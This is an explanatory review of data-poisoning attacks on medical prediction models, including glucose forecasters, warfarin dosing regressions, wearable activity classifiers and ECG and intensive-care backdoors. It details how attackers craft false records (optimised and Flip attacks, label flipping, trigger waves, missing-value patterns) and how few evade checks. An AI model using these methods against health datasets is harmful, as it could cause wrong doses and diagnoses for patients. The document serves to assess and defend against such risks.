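# Data poisoning of medical AI trained on crowdsourced and device-generated patient data

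## How patient data reach treatment models and how poisoning works

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly. It matters in medicine because software that predicts blood sugar, suggests insulin doses or warns of high blood pressure increasingly learns from readings from patients' own devices. Often no nurse or laboratory checks these readings before they enter the dataset. Someone who controls a few devices or volunteer accounts could send false readings, which might corrupt a model badly enough to change other patients' treatment.

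A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the formula's predictions fit a collection of past records as closely as possible. A contributor is any device, account, patient or hospital whose data are used in training.

### From a sensor to a training row

Many people with type 1 diabetes, who need to take insulin, wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor that estimates the sugar level in the fluid under the skin, typically every five minutes. Suppose it reads 142 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The sensor sends this reading over Bluetooth to a phone app, which displays it and passes it on to a cloud server (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*).

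Dexcom, a large maker of these sensors, stores its users' readings on its own server. Other companies' apps can fetch a reading from there after a delay of one hour in the United States and three hours elsewhere, according to Dexcom's *endpoint overview* for software developers. The number may have changed by then, because Dexcom, starting with its G6 sensors, smooths stored readings over three consecutive values. It recommends that developers use the smoothed value where one exists, so the archive may hold 139 when the patient saw 142.

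Patients can also donate their data. Tidepool, a nonprofit whose software gathers data from diabetes devices, lets users opt in to donation from their profile settings. It removes names, exact birth dates, free-text notes and device serial numbers, replaces the account identifier with a one-way code, and licenses the pooled records to researchers and device makers. Schoenen (2025), in *Our Largest Dataset Yet*, put the number of donors above 50,000. Donors can later stop sharing, but Tidepool cannot recall data it has already shared. Removing identifiers protects privacy, but it also prevents researchers who receive the data from tracing a suspicious record to a physical device.

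Wolff, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *MetaboNet*, merged many such collections into one table of 3,135 people with type 1 diabetes, 300 of them from Tidepool. They put every reading on a common five-minute grid. A glucose reading of 142 is stored in a row with a code for the person, the time, the insulin delivered in those five minutes and any carbohydrates eaten. The team ran range checks, compared device dates with enrolment periods and removed duplicates, which amounted to 788 days of data from five people. A range check that catches a glucose value of 4,000 will still miss a 142 that should have been 70, because 142 is a plausible reading.

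The last step turns rows into training examples. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) uses the freely downloadable part of MetaboNet, which excludes the Tidepool records. It fills gaps of up to 30 minutes by linear interpolation, then slides a window along each person's record. A full window holds 15 hours of history (180 readings), from which the model has to predict the next hour (12 readings). If the window advances one reading at a time, a single reading can appear in up to 192 overlapping examples. Any count of false records therefore depends on the stage at which they are counted.

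Many automated insulin delivery systems, in which software adjusts a pump, use forecasts like these to decide how much insulin to deliver. A forecast that is too high can lead the system to deliver insulin the patient does not need. The MetaboNet-Bench models are research models, but a manufacturer would presumably train its own in a similar way, using the company's archive instead of the public table.

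### Who and what supplies the data

Glucose monitors are one of several data sources, and the largest current example uses wearables. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model called SensorFM on minute-by-minute summaries of heart rate, movement, sleep, skin temperature and similar signals from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users who had opted in. They first hid parts of each record and had the model fill them in, which requires no diagnosis. They then fitted small prediction formulas on top of the model, using data from 13,985 study participants for whom they had blood tests, questionnaires or reported diagnoses. Finally, they passed the predictions to a language model that writes health summaries.

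Participants typed many of the answers in that second stage themselves, reporting their diagnoses and medicines and completing mood and stress surveys on a phone. Symptom apps collect similar information. A person can falsify these answers without tampering with a device.

Recent Apple Watches include a hypertension notification that looks for signs of high blood pressure in 30 days of readings from the watch's optical sensor. According to Apple (2025), more than 100,000 study participants supplied data for it. The first stage learned from unlabelled pulse recordings, and the second linked those recordings to blood-pressure cuff measurements that volunteers took at home. The labelled set held only 3,216 people. A hundred fake participants would be less than 0.1% of the full group and about 3% of the labelled set, although they would first have to get into Apple's studies.

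Glucose models rest on far fewer people:

- GluFormer, the subject of *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data* (2026), learned from 10,812 adults, most of them without diabetes.
- A forecasting model from Johns Hopkins learned from 15.96 million readings, but these came from just 592 patients.
- Li, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *GlucoFM*, trained a research prototype on 477 people from five pooled cohorts. One cohort of 192 people supplied 75,330 of the 109,066 hours, so its average member accounts for about 0.36% of everything the model learned from.

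Clinical records are the oldest source. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) lists models that diagnose diabetes from electronic health records, which mix structured entries such as medication histories with free text. Institutions usually contribute these records.

### Whose treatment a false reading can change

Whether an attacker can poison a model through device data depends on when the model is trained. Apple locked its algorithm after development, so data recorded by watches today do not change it. To poison it, an attacker would have had to join the studies used to develop it before training ended.

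Developers retrain other models periodically on new data. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) argued in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that regular updating makes poisoning easier. Each retraining is another chance to insert false records. MetaboNet's maintainers plan a similar process, with new training data in each release. They intend to keep the test set fixed, which at least prevents later contributions from changing the data used to evaluate models.

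Developers make a personalised model by training a base model on many patients' data and then adjusting it to one patient's history. A false reading in that history corrupts only that patient's version, but a false record in the base model's training data can affect every patient's version.

Attacks on one person's own app work differently. In November 2025, Dexcom announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared Smart Basal, which uses sensor data to advise adults with type 2 diabetes on their long-acting insulin (Dexcom, 2025). A false reading could lead to a wrong dose for the wearer. Elnawawy and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on a glucose-prediction system by altering readings on their way to a trained model. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes a model's inputs but not its training data. It harms the patient whose inputs are changed, and it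 ends when the false inputs end.

Poisoning changes a model's parameters, so even patients with uncompromised devices and correct readings get wrong outputs until someone replaces the model. A single false reading can cause an immediate wrong output in the wearer's app, and can also poison a later model if it is archived and used for training.

Elnawawy and colleagues judge evasion easier than poisoning because it requires fewer false inputs. They also found that most of the devices open to training-time attacks were in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where the same instruments record many patients.

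### Kinds of poisoning

The simplest possible model shows the mechanism. Let it predict the same number for everyone, namely the average of its training records. If the genuine records average $m$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all records is false with value $v$, the prediction moves by

$$\varepsilon\,(v - m).$$

The poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of records that are false, which equals $p/(n+p)$ for $n$ genuine records and $p$ false ones. If 2% of records are false and each is 100 mg/dL too high, every patient's prediction rises by 2 mg/dL.

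Real models have many parameters, and an attacker can place false records where they do the most damage. Jagielski and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^\ast) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\ast \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, \theta).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta^\ast$ that minimize the loss $L$, a measure of misfit, on the genuine records $D_{tr}$ and the false records $D_p$ together. The left-hand part is the attacker's search for the false records that maximize the resulting model's error $W$ on a set of clean records $D'$.

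Poisoning attacks are either untargeted or targeted, depending on the choice of $D'$. In untargeted poisoning, $D'$ represents patients in general, and the attacker wants predictions to get worse overall. In targeted poisoning, $D'$ contains only chosen patients or a chosen group, and the attacker wants everyone else's predictions to stay the same. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the model's average accuracy may barely change.

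A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor might estimate heart risk correctly for everyone except people whose data contain one odd sequence of pulse values. Tests will miss the fault unless their data happen to include that sequence. For the backdoor to have any effect, the attacker must either insert the trigger into someone's data or choose a pattern that occurs naturally.

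### Training without pooling the data

SensorFM's developers and the builders of the glucose datasets gathered records in one place. Federated learning avoids this. The contributors, which may be phones or hospitals, keep their data, and training runs in rounds of four steps:

1. A server sends the current model to the contributors.
2. Each contributor trains that model further on its own data.
3. Each sends back an update, meaning the change in the parameters, and keeps the data.
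4. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

The formula in the fourth step is the aggregation rule. The plainest one is an average in which contributors with more data count for more:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the update from contributor $k$, $n_k$ is the number of records it holds, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ contributors.

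Under this arrangement, a dishonest contributor can still train on false data, which is data poisoning, but can also skip the training and send a manipulated update, which is model poisoning. Plain averaging does not limit the effect of such an update. If ten contributors hold equal amounts of data and nine send a change of +1 for some parameter while the tenth sends −19, the average is −1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Inspecting individual updates would reveal the −19 at once. However, many designs use secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, because a single update can leak private information about the data behind it.

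### Two positions

Some researchers consider a few compromised contributors a serious danger. Jagielski and colleagues warned in 2018 that an attacker controlling a few devices could submit fake sensor measurements, which would then train models applied to a large set of patients. They supported this concern with an experiment on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Drawing on 41 security studies, Abtahi argues in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) that 100 to 500 false samples can compromise a health-care model whatever the size of its training set, so even millions of honest contributors would not dilute the attack. The resulting errors look like ordinary model errors or familiar health disparities, and Abtahi estimates that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and longer in federated systems, where it is hard to tell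 who sent what. The paper's eight attack scenarios are projections, not recorded incidents.

The opposing view is that poisoning through patients' devices is possible in principle, but the danger in practice is much smaller than experiments suggest because they assume powers that real attackers seldom have. In the strongest published attacks, the attacker has the training data and the learning algorithm. An outsider would have to guess both, bring enough false contributors into a programme that screens its participants, and get their records past the developers' data cleaning. The damage would then have to survive testing on people the attacker never reached, such as the separate study of 2,229 participants that Apple ran before releasing its notification. If developers lock a model, it can't be poisoned after training ends. Anyone who wants to hurt a particular patient could do so more directly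 by altering that patient's own readings.

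## The case for concern: false records in a warfarin dosing model

Jagielski and colleagues supported their warning about compromised devices with an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They added false patient records to the model's training data until these made up a fifth of it. The predicted weekly dose then changed by at least 139% for half of patients.

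The paper bases its warning on a forecast that software will adjust treatment in real time using information crowdsourced from many participants. Its source is a 2016 article on the industry website TechEmergence, now called Emerj. The 2018 version, *Machine Learning Healthcare Applications*, describes companies pooling data from mobile devices, but adds that the industry still seemed to be experimenting with using such data to change treatment in real time. It lists automatic dosing among future applications. Automated insulin delivery has since made part of the forecast real. The warfarin data, however, came from research groups and contained nothing from patients' own devices.

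### Predicting a warfarin dose

Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, and the margin between the two is narrow. Doctors monitor the drug's effect with a blood test, the INR (international normalised ratio), which measures how long blood takes to clot. Most patients on warfarin should have an INR between 2 and 3.

The dose that achieves this varies widely from person to person. Two genes matter most: VKORC1, which codes for the protein that warfarin blocks, and CYP2C9, which codes for an enzyme that breaks warfarin down. According to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, variants of these genes and non-genetic factors together explain about half of the variation in dose. The same review describes the dataset that Jagielski and colleagues used, which contains the records of more than 5,700 patients, pooled by a consortium of 22 research groups in 11 countries.

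Each record lists a patient's demographic details, reason for taking warfarin, gene variants and other medicines, along with the dose. That makes 67 features, or 167 once each category becomes its own yes-or-no column. Jagielski and colleagues kept only patients whose INR lay between 2 and 3, for whom the recorded dose was presumably about right. They used 1,400 of these records, to match the size of a house-price dataset they also attacked. They split the records equally into training, validation and test sets, and averaged their results over five runs.

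The model is a linear regression. It multiplies each feature $x$ by a weight $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and outputs a dose. Training picks the weights and the constant that minimise

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top x_i+b-y_i\right)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

The sum is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted dose and the recorded dose $y_i$. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the model from fitting quirks of the training data. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiment's two main models differ only in this penalty. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, while LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

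A linear model is realistic for warfarin. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* explains that the published equations that predict a dose from a patient's genes are linear regressions fitted to groups of patients.

### Searching for the most damaging records

The attacker faces the two-level problem set out earlier, which is to choose false records that maximise $W$, the error of a model then trained on them. Changing any false record would change the model that the developer's training produces, so the attacker has to predict that change. In the strongest attack on the warfarin data, $W$ was the resulting model's loss $L$ on the genuine training records alone.

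There are far too many possible sets of false records to try them all. Jagielski and colleagues instead improve an initial set step by step:

1. Copy some genuine records at random and move each dose to the opposite end of the range. A patient in the upper half gets the lowest dose, and a patient in the lower half gets the highest.
2. Train the model on the genuine and false records together.
3. Take one false record and work out which small change to its features and dose would raise $W$ fastest. Move it that way, without leaving the range of values found in the data.
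4. Retrain, go on to the next false record, and keep cycling until $W$ stops rising.

The third step needs the gradient of $W$, its rate of change as the false record $z_c=(x_c,y_c)$ moves:

$$\nabla_{z_c}W=-\left(\nabla_{z_c}\nabla_\theta L\right)\left(\nabla_\theta^2L\right)^{-1}\nabla_\theta W.$$

Training stops at the bottom of a valley in $L$, where the slope is zero. Moving a false record tilts the valley slightly, and the first factor measures this tilt. The parameters then shift to the new bottom. The second factor, the inverse of the valley's curvature, determines how far they shift, since the same tilt moves the bottom of a shallow valley further than that of a steep one. The last factor converts this shift into a change in error on genuine patients.

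The formula is easy to check on the simplest model, which predicts the average of its $N$ training records for everyone. For this model, the first two factors, with the minus sign, multiply to $1/N$. If one false value is raised by 100, the formula therefore gives a rise of $100/N$ in everyone's prediction, which matches the change in the average.

This calculation is exact for linear regression because the loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss may have several, and the computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so attackers have to approximate.

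The gradient also explains why the false records end up at extreme values. For regression without a penalty, Jagielski and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to a false record's dose is proportional to the gap between the poisoned and the clean model's predictions for that record. If the poisoned model already predicts too high a dose there, the attack raises the false dose, which raises the model's prediction further and widens the gap. The wider gap makes the gradient larger, so the false dose keeps rising until it reaches the limit of the permitted range.

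The false records' features also drift towards the edge of the data, where there are few genuine patients to counteract them and a small tilt in the fit changes predictions far away. A false record in the middle has little effect because hundreds of genuine patients nearby keep the fit in place.

Earlier attacks were designed for models that sort cases into classes, and they changed only a false record's features, leaving its label fixed. In a dosing model the label is the dose, a continuous number, so the attacker can adjust it too. The new attack does this, and also uses a different starting point and a different objective. Its largest gain was on house-price data, where it produced 6.83 times the error of the older method.

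If the most damaging records lie at the extremes, an attacker can create them without computing a gradient. The paper's faster statistical attack, StatP, needs only query access to the model, the mean of each feature, and the covariances, which describe how features vary together. It draws fake patients from a bell-shaped distribution with those means and covariances, then rounds every feature to its minimum or maximum. It gives each fake patient the dose at the opposite end of the range from the model's prediction. On a set of loan records, StatP took about a hundredth of a second, while the optimised attack took 160 seconds against LASSO. On the warfarin data, the two attacks did similar damage to ridge regression.

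### What happened to the doses

Jagielski and colleagues compared the clean model's predictions with those of a model poisoned by the optimised attack, at a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Quantile | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction (mg per week) | 15.5 | 21 | 30 | 41.53 | 52.5 |
| Change with ridge | 31.54% | 87.50% | 150.99% | 274.18% | 459.63% |
| Change with LASSO | 37.20% | 93.49% | 139.31% | 224.08% | 358.89% |

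Each row is sorted separately, so the values in a column may come from different patients. The 0.5 column shows that the clean model predicted 30 mg or less for half of patients, and that predictions changed by at least 150.99% with ridge or 139.31% with LASSO for half of patients. For one patient in ten, the change was at least 459.63% with ridge or 358.89% with LASSO. The paper's text calls the LASSO figure of 359% a maximum, but it is the 0.9 quantile, so some changes were probably larger.

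The percentages do not show whether the predicted doses rose or fell. Because a dose cannot fall by more than 100%, the prediction must have more than doubled for at least half of patients, unless the model produced negative doses, which a linear formula can do. For a patient on 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% means about 72 mg, which carries a serious risk of bleeding.

The team tested poisoning rates of up to 20%. They note that earlier studies rarely went higher, because an attacker in a crowdsourced system can control only a small fraction of the participants. The 20% limit is a ceiling for experiments, not an estimate of what real attackers could manage. At 8%, less than half the top rate, the dose still changed by 75.06% for half of patients, about half the change at 20%.

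All of this is untargeted poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues left targeted attacks for future work.

### How much the attacker has to know

The doses in the table come from a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Hardly anyone outside the developer's team would know all that.

Jagielski and colleagues also ran a black-box attack, in which the attacker has never seen the training data but has collected a substitute dataset. The attacker trains a private copy of the model on this substitute, uses the copy to design false records, and submits them to the real model's training set.

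On the warfarin data, the transferred optimised attack caused 1.092 times the error of the original with LASSO and 1.301 times with ridge. For StatP the ratios were 0.971 and 0.927. The optimised attack probably did more harm even though the attacker knew less because its step-by-step search finds a good set of false records but not necessarily the best one, so a search on other data can happen to find a better one. Its ratios varied much more on house prices, from 0.479 to 1.779.

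The term "black-box" understates what the attacker knows. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, call the attack grey-box because the attacker still knows the algorithm and the features and has data with the same distribution as the real training set. An attacker could plausibly know this much about a warfarin model, since the consortium's data are public and the dosing equations are published. If the model were trained on a company's private data, the attacker would have to guess more.

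Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, dropped most of these assumptions. Their attack, Flip, requires no knowledge of the model and no queries to it. The attacker needs a smaller dataset of the same kind and must know the range of doses that would pass as valid. Flip picks the patients whose doses lie closest to either end of that range, keeps their other details, and moves the dose to the opposite end, so that a patient who needs very little warfarin is recorded as needing the maximum.

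| Attack | Data needed | Algorithm known? | Access to the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, white-box | The training data | Yes | Full |
| Optimised, "black-box" | A substitute dataset | Yes | None |
| StatP | Means and covariances | No | Queries |
| Flip | A substitute dataset and the dose range | No | None |

With 2% false records in the warfarin data, the median error across seven kinds of model rose by about 30%, from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week. The number of acceptable doses, which Müller and colleagues defined as predictions within 20% of the dose the patient needed, fell by about 21%. This result is arguably more worrying than the greater damage in the 2018 table, because the attacker knew so little and supplied so few of the records.

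One of the seven models, Huber regression, hardly changed, going from 8.40 to 8.46. It limits the influence of records far from the fitted line, so it can easily discount crude false records like Flip's. Optimised false records can be harder to discount. On house-price data, Jagielski and colleagues found that Huber regression made the damage from such records worse, although their own defence, TRIM, kept the error within 1% of the clean model's.

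### From invented patients to a few devices

These percentages are easier to judge as counts of false records. A third of 1,400 records is about 467 genuine training records. An attacker would need to add about 41 false records to reach 8% of the total, or about 117 to reach 20%. Each false record describes an invented patient with gene variants, a medical history and a stable dose. If Müller and colleagues began with all 5,700 patients, their 2% would be roughly 70 invented patients.

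A few institutions could produce records like these, but a few phones or watches could not. Müller and colleagues count 59 contributors to the warfarin data, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so one dishonest contributor of typical size could come close to their 2%. Reaching 8% would take about five. By another count, the data came from 22 research groups, and two of those would be enough to reach 8%. The experiments therefore support the warning about "a few contributors" if that means a few hospitals or research centres.

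The warfarin results better support the claim about "a few devices" when a model learns from fewer people. The Johns Hopkins glucose model used 592 patients. An attacker would need to add about 51 fake patients with records of average length to make up 8% of its data, or about 12 to make up 2%. For the 3,216 people in Apple's labelled blood-pressure set, the same shares would take about 280 and 66. Twelve compromised sensors are fairly close to "a few devices", but 280 fake study participants are not. These estimates hold only if the damage depends on the share of false records rather than their number, which researchers dispute.

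The warfarin model also differs from models that learn from sensors. Linear regression has one weight per feature for all patients, so a false record at the edge of the data shifts the predictions for everyone. A neural network can fit the false records in a region with few genuine patients and leave its other predictions almost unchanged. Müller and colleagues observed this with the StatP attack. When false records made up 10% of the training data, a neural network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055.

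Flip overcomes this by attaching false doses to realistic patient details, so that no curve can fit both the genuine and the false records. Even so, the neural network lost fewer acceptable warfarin doses than ridge regression did (11.41% against 22.34%), though it was also less accurate to begin with. Flexible models seem to be harder to poison with crude records, but these results give no reason to think they are safe. The results are also weak evidence about networks that forecast glucose from hours of readings, because none of these teams attacked one.

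### Stronger attacks since 2018

Later work on regression has mostly tried to do more damage with the same number of false records. Wen and colleagues had the attacker maximize the model's error on the whole training set, including the false records, and got larger errors than the 2018 attack at the same poisoning rate. Part of that training error is the model's failure to fit the false records, which harms no patient, so a higher training error does not necessarily mean worse doses.

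Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, returned to the warfarin data. Their version has three numerical features and 38 categorical ones, such as gene variants. Earlier attacks either left the categories unchanged or treated them as numbers and rounded the result. The new method changes each fake patient's categories to whichever ones push the prediction furthest off, so every record keeps a valid form.

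The training data included 300 genuine records, and doses were scaled to run from 0 to 1. On unseen patients, the mean squared error was 0.0042 at a poisoning rate of 4% and 0.0257 at 20%, which means the typical error grew from about 6.5% of the full dose range to 16%. The effect is large, but little of it comes from the new method, since the best earlier attack was only 3.56% weaker at the 4% rate and 1.16% weaker at the 20% rate.

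Nobody has shown that attacks on this dataset are approaching their limit, though such small gains might mean that they are. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues could find the provably worst attack with a commercial solver only when they shrank the problem to a single false record and at most two features of each type. The published warfarin results show how much damage particular attacks did, and a cleverer attacker might do more.

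The effect also varies greatly between datasets. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) reports attacks on models that use a linear formula to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no answer. One model detected breast cancer from biopsy measurements. Adding 10 false records to its roughly 205 genuine training records lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and adding 41 lowered it by 9.9. The smaller of these attacks added about 5% false records, and the same proportion lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for a model that detects counterfeit banknotes and by 26.0 points for a spam filter.

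Costa and colleagues suggest possible reasons for these differences, such as how confidently the clean model classifies each case, but they did not test them. They also let false records take values that no real biopsy could have, which favours the attacker. Until someone finds a rule that predicts the differences, researchers cannot apply the warfarin percentages to a glucose or blood-pressure model. They would have to attack each kind of model to learn how vulnerable it is.

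### Between the prediction and the patient

In all the warfarin experiments, Jagielski and colleagues measured only how much the model's predicted doses changed. None of the experiments included a check on those doses by a doctor, pharmacist or blood test.

Gene-based equations suggest a starting dose, and doctors then adjust it according to the INR. *Comparison of Two Different Techniques Of Warfarin Dosing Determination* studied 47 patients whose long-term doses had been set this way, and found that those doses agreed well with a gene-based calculator's. The INR test measures the patient's blood and does not depend on the model. If a poisoned model doubled the starting dose, the INR would climb and the doctor would have a reason to cut the dose. The danger would be greatest before the tests revealed the problem.

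A simple dose limit could block the most extreme errors, such as a prediction of 72 mg a week, because the clean model predicted 52.5 mg or less for nine patients in ten. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If a patient needs 21 mg a week and a poisoned model adds 75%, the result is about 37 mg, which is an ordinary dose for someone else. No fixed limit would catch that error, though an INR test should.

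## The case for concern: wearables, clinical records and language models

The warfarin attacks targeted models that learned from clinical research records. Other researchers have poisoned models more like those that learn from patients' devices, such as models that recognise movements from a phone's motion sensors or heart rhythms from a portable recorder. The amount of false data they needed varied widely. In a test on motion-sensor data, 1% false labels made little difference to accuracy but 5% reduced it substantially, while one backdoor attack using hospital records worked with 0.4% false data.

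### Classifiers for diseases and movements

In the earliest of these experiments, *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) attacked six learning algorithms using five health datasets, none of them from wearables. One aim, according to Qayyum and colleagues, was to stop models from diagnosing hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid that doctors treat with hormone tablets. The method generates extra training records that either push the model towards a chosen diagnosis or cause errors of any kind. It can work from summary statistics of the training data, and in some cases without any access to the data, though less well. It doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so a developer can't count on avoiding it by switching to another one.

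Motion sensors in phones and watches can show whether the wearer is walking, sitting or lying down, and a fall detector that calls for help relies on this kind of recognition. In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) attacked such recognition by changing the activity labels in the training data while leaving the sensor readings intact. They used a public dataset in which 30 volunteers performed six activities while wearing a smartphone, and gave randomly chosen training readings a random wrong label. Their four models lost no more than 3 percentage points of accuracy when 1% of labels were flipped, and between 8 and 21 points when 5% were flipped.

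Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, simulated a system that combines data from eight devices, including a glucose monitor and a pulse oximeter, and sorts the patient into one of eleven states such as sleeping, high blood pressure or stroke. They trained on 70% of their 17,000 records, so poisoning 10% of the training data meant altering about 1,190 records. Poisoning reduced accuracy less than the paper's most damaging attack, an evasion attack that lowered it by 32.27 points.

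Both teams tested three of the same kinds of model. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines the votes of many such trees. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at three poisoning rates.

| Model | Shahid, 10% | Shahid, 20% | Shahid, 30% | Newaz, 10% | Newaz, 20% | Newaz, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 12 | 47 | 65 | 1.65 | 2.03 | 2.15 |
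| Decision tree | 23 | 59 | 68 | 4.31 | 15.88 | 27.31 |
| Neural network | 23 | 67 | 75 | 10.28 | 13.14 | 27.32 |

With 30% of the data poisoned, a random forest lost 65 points in one study and about 2 in the other. The datasets differ, but the larger losses are hard to explain on any dataset. Suppose an attacker flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels and spreads the wrong ones evenly over the other $k-1$ activities. Among similar readings, the right label still outnumbers each wrong one as long as

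$$1-\varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon < \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

For six activities, the limit is 83%. A model that follows the most common label among similar readings should therefore lose little accuracy when 30% of labels are wrong. Even a decision tree that memorised every label would repeat a wrong one only about 30% of the time. But the tree that Shahid and colleagues trained fell to 18% accuracy, about what guessing would achieve. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its results at the higher rates.

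Newaz and colleagues' results have a different weakness. The team assembled its records from separate public databases, one of them synthetic, so the data probably don't show how readings from eight devices on one person would vary together.

Only about 22 people, three quarters of the volunteers, supplied the training data for the activity dataset, so a single volunteer who mislabelled everything would account for roughly 4.5% of it. The experiment, however, scattered the flipped labels across all the volunteers. One dishonest volunteer would mislabel only their own movements, and neither team tested whether a model might then learn the error for that person and hardly anyone else.

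Neither team attacked a treatment decision either. Shahid and colleagues warn that poisoning could make a system classify a fall caused by a heart attack as sitting, but falling was not one of the six activities in their study.

### Backdoors in heart recordings and hospital records

In untargeted poisoning, genuine records from similar patients weaken the effect of the false ones. A backdoor mostly avoids this because hardly any genuine records contain the trigger.

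*SoK* (2024), a survey of security research on health-care AI, includes a backdoor experiment on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. The experiment used 8,528 recordings from a portable ECG recorder made by AliveCor. A neural network sorted them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat for which doctors often prescribe blood thinners such as warfarin, so a false finding could lead to unnecessary treatment.

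The trigger was a small wave added to the signal for 2% of the recording's length. When 5% of the training recordings contained it and were labeled "atrial fibrillation", the network gave that diagnosis for 97.67% of test recordings with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary recordings fell only slightly, from 85.08% to 83.05%. With 1% of the training recordings poisoned, the trigger never worked.

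One percent of the recordings is about 85 and 5% is about 426, or somewhat fewer if the team set some aside for testing. One person with one recorder could make 426 half-minute recordings in under four hours. They would also have to add the wave to each signal and control the diagnosis attached to it, but clinicians often assign the diagnoses in medical datasets.

The same team repeated the attack with federated learning, dividing the training among 100 simulated contributors and combining their updates by plain averaging. In the smallest attack, 20 contributors put the trigger in 10% of their recordings, and the backdoor worked 22.8% of the time. When the same 20 put it in 40% of their recordings, the backdoor worked 60.3% of the time. If all contributors held equal amounts of data, the poisoned recordings made up 2% of the total in the first case and 8% in the second.

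*SoK* reports that success rose consistently with both the number of dishonest contributors and the share of data each one poisoned, but its figures support this only for the share. When each dishonest contributor poisoned 10% of their recordings, raising the number of these contributors from 20 to 50 lowered the success rate to 17.0%. Federated training also seems to have made this backdoor harder to plant, since the attack was less successful with 8% false data than it was with 5% in the pooled dataset. The comparison is rough because the federated model was also worse at its ordinary task, with 70.2% accuracy before any attack.

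Missing values in hospital records can give an attacker a less obvious trigger. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used this trigger in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, with data from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymous patients at a Boston hospital. The models they attacked use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital.

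Each patient's record becomes a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, such as blood pressure. Staff can't measure everything every hour, so on average 57% of the cells are empty. Software fills an empty cell with the last known value, or with a standard value if there is none. It also gives the model a second grid, called a mask, that marks which values staff measured. The mask improves predictions because what staff choose to measure depends partly on the patient's condition.

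The attack uses the mask in three steps:

1. The attacker generates a pattern of gaps that resembles the patterns in genuine records.
2. In some training records, the attacker deletes or fills in values until the gaps match this pattern, and reverses the recorded outcome.
3. After training, the attacker imposes the same pattern on a patient's record, and the model gives the chosen prediction.

The false records contain no implausible values, so a range check would not catch them. Poisoning 0.4% of the training records made the backdoor work 98% of the time in the simplest of four models, a linear one. That is at most about 245 records, since the database holds 61,293 hospital stays. With 2% poisoned, all four models did worse than random guessing on patients with the trigger, while their performance on other patients hardly changed.

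Changing the measured values can also work. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021), an earlier paper by Joe and co-authors, reached success rates of 97% to 100% this way with its strongest trigger. The attack needed 3% false records to match what the gaps achieved with 0.4% on the linear model. *SoK* tried a similar trigger on the same prediction task and reported 94.05% success against a linear model with 1% of the records poisoned.

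Joe and colleagues could also restrict the damage to a chosen group, which in their test was patients who weighed more than 80 kilograms. They added the trigger to some lighter patients' records but left the outcomes correct, which trained the model to ignore the trigger in lighter patients. The method worked, but they assumed an attacker with complete control of the dataset before its release, which is far more control than someone contributing a few records would have.

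The attack also depends on the mask, which marks the missing values. If the model doesn't receive it, the pattern has little effect. Wearable data have gaps too, for instance when someone takes off a watch to charge it, but Joe and colleagues tested the attack only on hospital records. It would have little effect on a glucose model that receives interpolated values and no information about the gaps.

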